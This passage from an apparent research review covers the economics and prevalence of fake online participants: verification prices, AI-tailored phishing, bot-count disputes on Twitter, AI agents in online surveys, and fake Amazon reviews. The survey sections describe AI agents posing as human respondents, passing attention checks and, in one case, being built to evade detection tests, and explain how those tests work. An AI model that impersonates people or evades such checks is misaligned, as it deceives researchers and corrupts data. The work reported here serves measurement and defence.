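A fake participant on a dating app or marketplace also needs an account. Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk on an open market. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

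The COTSI team identified seventeen sellers and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, with four supplying the index's prices at any one time. Each average gives more weight to prices at which more verifications are on offer, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025.

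The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo ID. This is plausible because sellers need many phone lines, but a comparison between countries cannot separate the effects of the two. A change of law in one country would be a better test. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade, and the researchers propose using the index to track its effects.

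Prices also differ by platform. The global average price of a phone verification was $0.08 for the dating app Grindr, $0.11 for LinkedIn and $0.12 for Amazon, and Tinder and Amazon were among the platforms with the largest stocks on offer. The phone check is thus a very weak barrier in dating, hiring and online reviews. A usable account can cost more than the listed price of a verification because attempts can fail. When the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At 21%, a buyer who pays for every attempt spends almost five times the listed price per account. An account with some history, of the kind the supplement seller in the FTC case wanted, presumably costs even more.

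The team also examined eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so anyone using them to influence an election needs local numbers. The team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily address voters in another. Higher demand from influence operations would explain this pattern well, but prices alone don't identify the buyers, and they would also rise if the apps blocked more registrations before a vote.

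### Which cost AI lowers

Before AI, attackers had to choose whether phishing would be "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective", according to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024). Mass emails were cheap, and messages tailored to one person were expensive. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI changes this by sending simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails AI had tailored to each recipient, and 24.2% for emails people had tailored by hand.

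Human-written emails still drew more clicks, but the AI emails cost only about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. To match that cost per click, a human-written email would have to cost about 7 cents, or 17 seconds of work at $15 an hour. Getting someone to click is far from getting them to pay, and the experiment covered only one university.

Frauds that need conversation can earn far more than Storm did. For *Anansi* (2026), researchers built a system in which AI posed as a job seeker and answered fake job offers sent by text message and chat apps. Over ten months it conversed with more than 1,900 scammers. The scammers typically made small genuine payments, then tried to extract large sums in cryptocurrency. From the scammers' wallets, the researchers estimated that victims had sent about $12.3 million, with individual operations taking between hundreds of dollars and over $2 million.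 The estimate covers only scams that reached the researchers, so the total for all such scams is unknown.

For a fake that must hold a conversation, the break-even formula needs terms for labour and the account:

break-even response rate = (labour per contact + account price ÷ contacts before removal) ÷ income per success

When a platform removes an account quickly, the account's price is spread over fewer contacts, so each contact costs more. Suppose, for illustration, that each success brings in $500, and that contacting one person costs $1 in a human worker's time or 3 cents with AI, the cost of one of Czybik and colleagues' emails. The table uses the index's average account prices for the US and Japan.

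| Account price | Contacts before removal | Break-even with human labour | Break-even with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 100 | 1 success in 500 | 1 in 15,300 |
| $0.26 | 10 | 1 in 490 | 1 in 8,900 |
| $4.93 | 100 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 6,300 |
| $4.93 | 10 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 960 |

Making accounts expensive and removing them quickly hardly matters when people do the work, because wages are most of the cost. Once AI removes most of the wages, the same two measures raise the required success rate about sixteenfold. Defences that looked pointless against staffed scam compounds could therefore be much more useful against automated ones. The AI operation in the worst row still needs fewer successes than the human one in the best row. The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a long conversation costs more than one email and a person may still have to collect the money.

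Defenders can also raise scammers' labour costs by wasting their time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulates AI decoys that pose as victims and keep scammers talking. Scammers pay for every turn of conversation, and in the simulation they lose money only once decoys make up more than 55% of their targets. If decoys take up as much of a scammer's time as real victims do, a tenfold cut in the cost of conversation would raise that threshold to more than 95%.

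## Prevalence estimates: how many participants are fake, and why the counts disagree

Low costs explain why someone would run fake accounts, but not what share of an institution's participants are fake. This prevalence has been hard to measure even on Twitter (now X), where researchers could for years download public accounts and posts in bulk. Estimates for Twitter ranged from under 5% to a third. Researchers now disagree in much the same way about the prevalence of AI in online surveys.

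### Counting bots on Twitter

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that between 9% and 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, or accounts controlled by software. They trained a classifier on about 15,000 known bots and 16,000 verified humans. It scored each account between 0 and 1 using 1,150 features, such as the timing of its posts and the accounts it followed. The known bots were several years old, so the team and four volunteers also labelled 3,000 more recent accounts by hand. Pairs of labellers agreed on only 75% of the accounts they had both seen.

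The team then scored about 14 million accounts. A classifier trained only on the older bots put the share of bots at 9%, and one trained only on the hand-labelled accounts put it at 15%. The published range therefore reflects the choice of training data. It does not account for classification errors. On the hand-labelled accounts, the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the humans and missed 11% of the bots.

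### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

The accounts that a detector flags are a mixture of fakes it has caught and genuine users it has mistaken for fakes:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a site has 1,000 accounts, all of them human, a detector with a 15% false-positive rate will flag about 150. So if the detector flags 15% of accounts on another site, that site may have no bots. The next table applies the correction to a flagged share of 15%, using the 89% detection rate that Varol and colleagues measured.

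| False-positive rate | True share of bots |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 15% | 0% |

The 15% error rate on the hand-labelled accounts doesn't apply to Twitter as a whole, so it doesn't show that Twitter had no bots. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of humans should flag at least 15% of any population, but the classifier trained on older bots flagged only 9%. Its false-positive rate on ordinary accounts must therefore have been at most 9%. The hand-labelled accounts were probably unusually hard to judge, because the team drew 300 from each tenth of the score range, whereas most Twitter users score low and are easy to recognise as human. Nobody measured the error rate for Twitter as a whole. Scoring 14 million accounts doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the detector's bias.

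### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Varol and colleagues' system became Botometer, a free tool that hundreds of later studies used to count bots. Few of those studies looked at the accounts it flagged, but Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) did in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*.

A study of people who followed German political parties on Twitter reported that the share of bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same cut-off score, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers. With the more usual, lower cut-off, it flagged 67%. They read the posts and conversations of 109 flagged accounts, spread evenly across the scores, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only once, which was enough to get a very high bot score.

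Their other case was a study of vaccine discussions, in which Botometer had flagged about 198,000 of 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 121 of these. They judged 116 to be human, including a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five were automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. If that sample is typical, Botometer wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the humans in the study, but true bots were so rare that about 96% of the accounts it flagged were people.

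Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the method is circular. Researchers have to choose a score above which an account counts as a bot, and the best choice depends on how common bots are, which is what they are trying to find out. Botometer offered a second score that allowed for this by assuming that 15% of accounts were bots. That figure came from Varol and colleagues' own estimate, which nobody had verified by hand.

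The tool's results for known humans were also erratic. It classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018 but 0.4% a year later, possibly because its developers had added their accounts to its training data as examples of humans. It also missed 61% of one collection of genuine bots.

Their conclusion that the best guess for the German parties is zero bots is slightly too strong. Finding none in 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, or about 7,000 accounts and 1.4% of all the followers. They did not check the accounts that Botometer had classed as human. A careful bot could also have fooled them, or Varol and colleagues' volunteers, and Twitter might already have deleted the most blatant ones. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that most of the accounts in many published bot counts were people.

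### The Twitter takeover dispute

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July, partly on the grounds that the company had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up "fewer than 5%" of its monetizable daily active users, the accounts that logged in on a given day through a service able to show ads. Musk's side answered that a third of visible accounts might be fake.

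Both methods appear in Twitter's court filing, reprinted in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022). Twitter had employees review about 100 randomly chosen accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter, using data that outsiders could not see. Twitter was right that Musk made a statistical error in calling the sample meagre, because with 9,000 accounts and a share near 5%, chance would move the result by only about half a percentage point. The weak point was the reviewers' judgement. Twitter warned investors that the true number could be higher, and outsiders could not check how often its reviewers were wrong.

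Musk's analysts ran Botometer on Twitter's public stream of posts. Twitter replied that Botometer had classed Musk himself as a likely bot. It also said the stream included many accounts that it didn't count as daily users and left out most of those it did, because most people who log in on a given day read without posting. If, for illustration, 30% of daily users post, a third of those who post are fake, and everyone who only reads is genuine, then 10% of daily users are fake. Musk's filing made a similar adjustment and put the fake share of daily users at 10% or more. An advertiser who pays to reach readers would want the share among daily users, while someone deciding whether to trust a reply would want the share among accounts that post.

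"False or spam accounts" is also a different category from "bots". Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, distinguishes promotional accounts, fake followers, bots, malicious accounts and hacked ones. People run many of the malicious accounts by hand, and fake followers bought in bulk often do nothing but follow. Botometer detects signs of automation, so it could easily miss a synthetic participant run by a human.

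Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the case reached trial, so no court ruled on the numbers. Later estimates were also inconclusive. *BotPercent* (2023) put bots at 8% to 14% of the users who interacted with two polls Musk held about running the site. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found higher Botometer scores after the takeover but warned that the average could have risen because humans left. Twitter then began charging heavily for research access to its data, which has made bots harder for outsiders to study, according to *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024).

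### Online surveys: what an agent can do and how many there are

The survey dispute began with a demonstration that an AI agent could pass as a human respondent, not with a count of fake participants. Westwood gave the agent a prompt of about 500 words and a made-up identity for each trial. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also adjusted its knowledge to its character, naming 95.5% of US state capitals when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished high school.

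Westwood acknowledged that he had no precise measure of how much AI fraud was happening. Rothschild and colleagues pressed this point and also criticised him for withholding his code, which prevented others from testing the agent.

Early attempts to find bots in real survey data repeated the mistakes of the Twitter studies. Webb and Tangney (2022) treated poor-quality responses to one questionnaire as the work of bots and reported that fewer than 3% of responses came from humans. Later papers attributed most such responses to people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots had produced the unnatural-looking response times in one of their datasets from the survey company Prolific. Chetverikov's *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026)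 compared the data with an offline dataset from a similar task and argued that the suspicion was unfounded. Van der Stigchel's team accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their markers could not establish the presence of bots. But they also posted videos of bots completing three typical experiments, which supports their warning that agents can do such tasks.

### Two field tests for AI agents

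Later researchers tested their detectors on known humans and known AI agents before using them. In one such study, a field check funded by Prolific, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). The detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or fewer everywhere else.

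Their main detector was Prolific's authenticity check, which looks for signs that software is operating the survey page. In a trial reported by Retraction Watch, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents (25 each by ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent) and cleared all 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, a flagged share of 1% could consist entirely of false alarms, but removing them from MTurk's 16% would lower it only to about 14%.

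The detection rate is the larger uncertainty, because the researchers could test the check only on agents they had, and it might miss a more elusive one. Gordon and colleagues have some evidence against this from the responses they flagged, which looked like the work of the simple scripted bots that have filled in surveys for decades. Those responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real AI agents beat humans on nearly all quality measures in the same survey. But this is little evidence about agents that escaped detection, since their responses would be among the best-looking in the data.

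Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reached higher figures with a different method. They put 12 AI-detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person. Several tests were useless because AI agents passed them, and others because more than 16% of the humans failed. The five that worked well were Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores visitors on how human they seem, and tests for unnatural typing, for knowledge that few humans have, and for obedience to instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

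Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five checks, while every commercial AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one. Zhang and colleagues measured both error rates, and the middle column of the table uses them to apply the correction. The last column instead assumes that 6% of honest people fail when they take the survey at home, the highest rate consistent with Prolific's result.

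| Platform | Respondents | Failed any test | Corrected, 2.4% false positives | Corrected, 6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
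| MTurk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 37.2% |

The last column seems closer to the truth, although the exact rate is a guess. Research assistants watched the 211 people, who had little chance to look up or paste in an answer. Someone at home can do both, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a person might fail. Someone who copies a whole question into a chatbot could also copy the invisible instruction. Some of these failures therefore probably came from people who used AI or were careless. The samples are also small enough for chance to move most figures by several points. None of this comes close to explaining MTurk's 41%, most of which came from the typing test that no one failed in person.

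Sophisticated agents could push the true figures up. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to build agents that could evade the tests. All six agents whose designers had not seen the survey failed. One whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes where a human took about 8. It also cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so nobody would run it for the money. The running cost will probably fall, though, and someone who wanted to sway a poll might pay it anyway.

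### People who let AI help

Most of the alarming survey figures concern AI-assisted participants. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed and pasted. They suspected that under 10% of participants in some Prolific groups, and over 80% on MTurk, had AI help with at least one written answer. They found no autonomous agents on either platform. Everyone had an approval rating above 98%, so a good record on MTurk did not rule out suspected AI help. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and their definition of AI use included people who only had a chatbot correct their grammar.

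Earlier estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question. In one survey, 34% of participants said they had used AI. On a task that asked MTurk workers to summarise a text, which chatbots do well, the estimate was 33% to 46%. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla and colleagues (2026) report that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying is a weak sign of AI use, since people also copy text to translate it or to save their own draft.

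Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat histories to measure AI use, rather than detectors based on writing style or typing. They found 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week and were willing to share both their chat histories and their records of completed studies. They matched the two by time, and a language model judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1.00% had such help. The share did not detectably rise over that period.

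Mistakes by the language model could not have hidden much ChatGPT help, because only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. The workers' use of other chatbots matters more, since 76.5% of them used another AI service at least monthly and Sehgal and colleagues could not see those conversations. If the workers used other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, the share of submissions with AI help would be about 2%. The estimate may be too high for workers in general, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average worker does. It may also be too low, because people who cheat a lot may have been less willing to share their histories, although those who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

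Counting people instead of submissions gives a very different number for the same workers. Of the 408, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Workers had completed an average of about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who used it once in a thousand submissions would probably be among the 68%. The heaviest users, 21 workers or 5% of the total, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the assisted share of all submissions would have been 0.4%.

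Asking people directly seems to underestimate AI use. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed another 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those they asked outright said they had used AI on a study. Others took part in a list experiment, reporting only how many statements on a list were true of them. Comparing lists with and without the statement about AI use gave an estimate of 14% without revealing any individual's answer. About 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, so if 68% of those have used it on a study, the true figure should be at least 43%. The comparison is rough because the 408 were experienced workers with long records. But anonymity hardly raised the figure, so workers may forget they used AI, or not think of a quick question to a chatbot as help.

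Assistance may have been rare because clicking through most surveys is quicker than consulting a chatbot. Longer and better-paid studies attracted more assistance, which fits this explanation. Punishment does not explain the rarity, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

An AI-assistance rate of 1% would do little harm to most studies. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses shrank a measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In another simulation they cite, a rate of 4.4% inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points, so researchers measuring rare opinions have more reason to worry.

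### Why the estimates differ

Estimates for Prolific and MTurk alone range from 1% to over 80%.

| What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents flagged as AI agents (Gordon and colleagues) | 1% or fewer | 11–16% |
| Respondents failing any of five AI tests (Zhang and colleagues) | 6% | 41% |
| Respondents suspected of AI help with a written answer (Xu and Malkin) | under 10% in some groups | over 80% |
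| Submissions with ChatGPT help, among weekly users (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1% | not studied |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who ever used it on a study (Sehgal and colleagues) | 68% | not studied |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Everyone counted in Prolific's 68% was a real person, so an employer or a journal would be seriously mistaken to read it as the share of fake participants. The 1% of submissions does not contradict that figure. Vendors add to the confusion with broad figures for "fraud". For example, CloudResearch's *AI Bots and the Real Threat to Online Research Data Quality* puts fraudulent or unusable survey responses at 30% to 40%, but attributes most of them to people working in click farms.

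Differences in detection methods explain part of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' typing test can catch a person who pastes from a chatbot, whereas Gordon and colleagues' main check looks for software operating the page. Zhang and colleagues would therefore get higher figures even from identical respondents. Gordon and colleagues also recruited people with high approval ratings, who may behave better than average.

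The sponsor is a fair reason for caution about the lowest figures. Andrew Gordon, the lead author of the ten-platform study, and one of his co-authors work for Prolific. Another co-author, David Rothschild, used to advise the company. Westwood declined to join the study, citing Prolific's financial stake, and objected that outsiders cannot test the authenticity check because Prolific has not released it. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has since used the results to promote the company, citing them in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026) alongside a guarantee that customers will get back twice the cost of any response from an AI agent.

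However, independent researchers have reached compatible results. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, found that Prolific had the lowest failure rate of the seven platforms they studied, statistically indistinguishable from that of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, also found little AI use on Prolific. Gordon and Rothschild co-authored one of the studies that found heavy AI use in summarising tasks, so not all the numbers they have published are reassuring. It seems reasonable to accept that AI agents were rare on Prolific in early 2026, and to give less weight to the exact figure of 1%. The result could go out of date quickly, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

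Hiring, dating and peer review have no estimates as well tested as these. The most quoted figure for job applicants is a forecast by the research firm Gartner that one in four profiles will be fake by 2028. A widely reported count of AI-written reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, depends on a detector's error rate, as the bot counts do.

These institutions can learn from how survey platforms enrol people. Respondents on MTurk failed Zhang and colleagues' tests about seven times as often as those on Prolific. Anyone can point the same AI agents at both platforms, so the agents' abilities cannot be the main reason for the difference. Zhang and colleagues checked how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. The platforms also attract different workers, so enrolment may not explain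 the whole gap. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

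## Sales and ratings data: what fake reviews do to an online marketplace

Researchers can measure the damage fake reviews do on Amazon, which a count of fakes does not show, by tracking a product's ratings, price and sales rank when its seller starts buying positive reviews. The best data come from 2019 and 2020, before AI could write a convincing review. Most of the reviewers were real people using their own accounts, so they were not synthetic participants, but they posed as independent customers while the seller was paying them.

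### How sellers bought five-star reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020 it found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests. A seller posted a photo of the product and some search terms, but left out the link to avoid detection by Amazon. A group member then found the product, bought it at full price and gave it five stars, preferably with photos and after a wait of about ten days. The seller refunded the price through PayPal and, for about 15% of products, also paid a commission averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted Americans whose accounts already had a history of reviews. Amazon labelled these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewers had bought the products.

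Research assistants picked posts from these groups as randomly as they could and tracked down the products on Amazon. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they identified about 1,500 products and recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting. The researchers followed the reviews, prices and sales ranks of these products and their competitors. Campaigns lasted 23 days on average, but half ended within six days. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, which may avoid fake reviews or buy them through channels that are harder to find.

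### What the reviews did to sales

When a fake review campaign began, the number of new weekly reviews roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20, and the products moved up Amazon's search results. The higher ratings faded within two to four weeks, and sales fell once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. The better search position lasted at least two months longer.

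Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising while recruiting fake reviews, so the reviews may not account for all of the gains. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who began recruiting around then gained far fewer reviews, but their prices and advertising changed in much the same way as other sellers' did. The researchers compared 74 of these sellers' products with 1,307 products whose campaigns began at other times.

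He and colleagues measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which a lower number means higher sales. After the review campaigns began, the rank number rose by about 22% for products that lost their reviews in the purge and fell by about 16% for those that kept them. The products that kept their reviews therefore ended up with a rank number about 31% lower than they would have had otherwise. The evidence is weaker because few products lost their reviews and because the pandemic reached American shoppers in the same weeks. The comparison adjusts for changes that affected all products alike, but not for those that affected some products more than others. However, the researchers found no such gap when they repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later. It seems well established that fake reviews raised sales, but the size of the effect is less certain.

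Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited reviewers in the groups, compared with 23% for competing products. But the average deleted review had been up for more than 100 days, and most campaigns lasted less than a month, so the seller had usually made the extra sales before Amazon acted.

### Which sellers cheat

Dellarocas's model left open whether better or worse sellers buy more fake positive reviews. To find out, Sherry He and colleagues studied the reviews honest customers wrote after the fake-review campaigns ended. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and new ratings fell below their pre-campaign level. Ratings should have held up if good products had been using fake reviews to get started. Products less than 60 days old did worst, and two months after the campaigns, more than 20% of their new ratings were one star.

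The wording of those one-star reviews suggests disappointment with the products themselves. They mentioned poor quality, products that stopped working and wasted money more often than one-star reviews of competing products did. Some may still exaggerate how bad the products were because the reviewers were angry at being misled.

The cost of a fake review helps explain why worse products would buy more of them. The number of extra sales that a fake review must generate to pay for itself is

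break-even sales = cost of one fake review ÷ profit on one extra sale

In an example from He and colleagues, two products sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other, which is better, costs $20. Each fake review costs the seller the price of making the product plus about $4.37 in sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. The $15 product earns $8 on a genuine sale, so it needs 2.4 extra sales to cover one fake review, while the better product earns $3 and needs 8.1. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and the value of repeat customers, both of which should matter more to a seller who plans to stay in business.

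According to He and colleagues' summary, Luca and Zervas (2016) used restaurant reviews flagged by Yelp's filter as a stand-in for fakes. Flagged reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and those with more close competitors. The filter is weaker evidence than a seller's own recruiting post, because its mistakes could also be more common for small, little-known businesses. Both studies found that businesses without a famous name do most of the cheating. Unlike the restaurants, however, the Amazon products had slightly higher ratings than their competitors, averaging 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them recruiting, though earlier campaigns could have inflated that figure.

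### Separating misinformation from mistrust

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) combines the Facebook data with a survey of shoppers' beliefs to measure the misinformation and mistrust effects of fake reviews separately.

They first estimated how good the products really were. They defined quality as the share of honest customers who would give five stars, and they counted a reviewer as fake if that person had given five stars to several products that bought reviews. By this measure, fake reviewers had written 47% of the five-star reviews for products known to buy them, but only 0.6% of the reviews for honest products. Average quality was 0.41 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. If a share f of a product's reviews are fake, shoppers see

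positive share = f + (1 − f) × quality

If 47% of a product's reviews are fake and positive, and 41% of its genuine reviews are positive, then 69% of all its reviews are positive. The average product with fake reviews therefore looks better than the average honest product.

In July 2023, Gandhi and colleagues asked 401 Amazon shoppers to look at real product pages and estimate the chance that each product had bought fake reviews. The shoppers could not tell which products had done so, giving average estimates of 42% for those that had and 39% for those that had not. Shoppers in a smaller survey could also read the reviews but did no better. On average, shoppers estimated that 31% of products had bought fake reviews, not far from the 19% in the researchers' data.

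Shoppers were also suspicious of the wrong products. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compared their beliefs with the record. Among the highest-rated products, sellers had bought fake reviews for 62% of those with the fewest reviews and 30% of those with the most. Shoppers guessed 49% and 44%. (Both true shares are too high for Amazon as a whole, because the sample centres on products whose sellers recruited reviewers in the groups.) Friedman and Resnick's model predicts that newcomers will suffer for other people's cheating, but these shoppers were only slightly more suspicious of new products.

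Gandhi and colleagues used weekly sales to estimate how shoppers weigh price against expected quality, then simulated the same market with and without fake reviews and shopper suspicion. The table shows changes from a market with no fakes and full trust, after sellers adjust their prices. Consumer welfare is the value shoppers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

| | Fakes, trusting shoppers | No fakes, suspicious shoppers | Fakes and suspicious shoppers |
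|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | −0.8% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Profits of sellers who buy fakes | +30% | −4% | +28% |
| Profits of honest sellers | −3% | −2% | −5% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

Misinformation does most of the harm to shoppers because it makes poor products look better than good ones. Shoppers who choose the poor product get something clearly worse, often at a higher price. Suspicion lowers shoppers' opinion of all products at once, so it rarely has this effect. With prices held fixed, suspicion alone caused about 150,000 mistaken choices but cost the average shopper only about one cent, because the alternatives were nearly as good. Sellers then cut prices by about 4 cents on products without fake reviews and 10 cents on products with them, because a good rating no longer set a product apart as clearly. These cuts saved shoppers more than the mistakes had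 cost them.

This is the reverse of Akerlof's car market, where all the harm came from mistrust. On Amazon, ratings still carried some information, so most purchases went ahead.

With both effects present, the average shopper lost about 15 cents, though the paper's introduction gives 24 cents. In the simulated markets, shoppers lost about $1.1 million in total and honest sellers lost $4.3 million in profit, while sellers who bought fake reviews gained $3.7 million. Fake reviews therefore mainly moved money from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and a regulator who looked only at shoppers would miss most of the harm.

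### Why quiet removal costs the platform money

Amazon takes a share of each sale. Fake reviews make shoppers overrate products and spend more, while suspicion of reviews makes them spend less. The same simulations estimate what Amazon would gain or lose if it changed its approach in a market with both fake reviews and suspicion.

| What Amazon does | Amazon's revenue | Consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|
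| Removes fakes quietly, and shoppers stay suspicious | −0.8% | +0.8% |
| Removes fakes, and shoppers learn to trust ratings | +1.0% | +0.7% |
| Leaves fakes up but persuades shoppers to trust ratings | +1.7% | −0.1% |

Removing fake reviews quietly is best for shoppers and worst for Amazon, because Amazon loses the inflated sales without regaining any trust. Amazon would earn most by advertising strict enforcement while removing only enough fake reviews to make the claim believable. Gandhi and colleagues doubt that a platform could keep this up for long, since disappointed customers would eventually notice. The same reasoning could apply to a dating app, whose fake profiles may help sell subscriptions until users notice them.

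Gandhi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether fake reviews raise Amazon's revenue overall. One passage gives a 0.35% gain, but the detailed results show the 1% loss in the first table. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they conclude that fakes ultimately harm the platform. The more secure finding is that Amazon benefits from removing fakes only if shoppers notice. Short-run revenue is also not all that matters to the company. He and colleagues report that Amazon said it had spent over $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people to fight fraud and abuse in 2019, although that covers much more than reviews.

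### How far the results depend on the model

The survey is one weak point. Shoppers who gave a probability of x% earned x cents if the product's seller had bought fake reviews and 100 − x cents if not. The researchers meant this to reward honest answers, but someone who thinks the chance is 40% earns 52 cents on average by saying so and 60 cents by answering 0%. Few shoppers seem to have worked this out, since most answers fell between 0% and 100%, but the payments can't have done much to make them accurate. Shoppers also put the chance that Amazon had bought fake reviews for its own gift card at 11% on average, which suggests that the answers overstate real suspicion.

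If shoppers are less suspicious than they said, misinformation accounts for even more of the harm. If nobody were suspicious, quietly removing fake reviews would still cost Amazon about 0.7% of its revenue. But Amazon would gain less from removing them publicly, because it would have little trust to win back.

Some of the estimates changed between versions of the model, but the ranking of Amazon's options did not. In the 2023 version, Gandhi and Hollenbeck estimated that shoppers were less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality than in the later version. Misinformation alone lowered shoppers' welfare by about 0.75%, almost the same as in the later version. But suspicion alone helped them more, raising their welfare by 0.4%, so their net loss was only 0.2%.

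UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* summarises the 2025 version, in which sellers who bought fake reviews sold 27.2% more units and honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer, close to the 25.4% and 4.1% reported a year earlier. The summary also reports that mistrust hurts honest sellers more than the fake reviews themselves do. The earlier results showed the opposite, so it is unsettled which does more harm.

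*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) estimates a loss of about 12 cents per dollar spent, based on a 10,000-person shopping experiment. This is much larger than the loss of about 0.6 cents per dollar in Gandhi and colleagues' simulation, partly because the two studies measure different things. In the simulation, about five in six purchases are of honest products, some of them cheaper because of the fakes.

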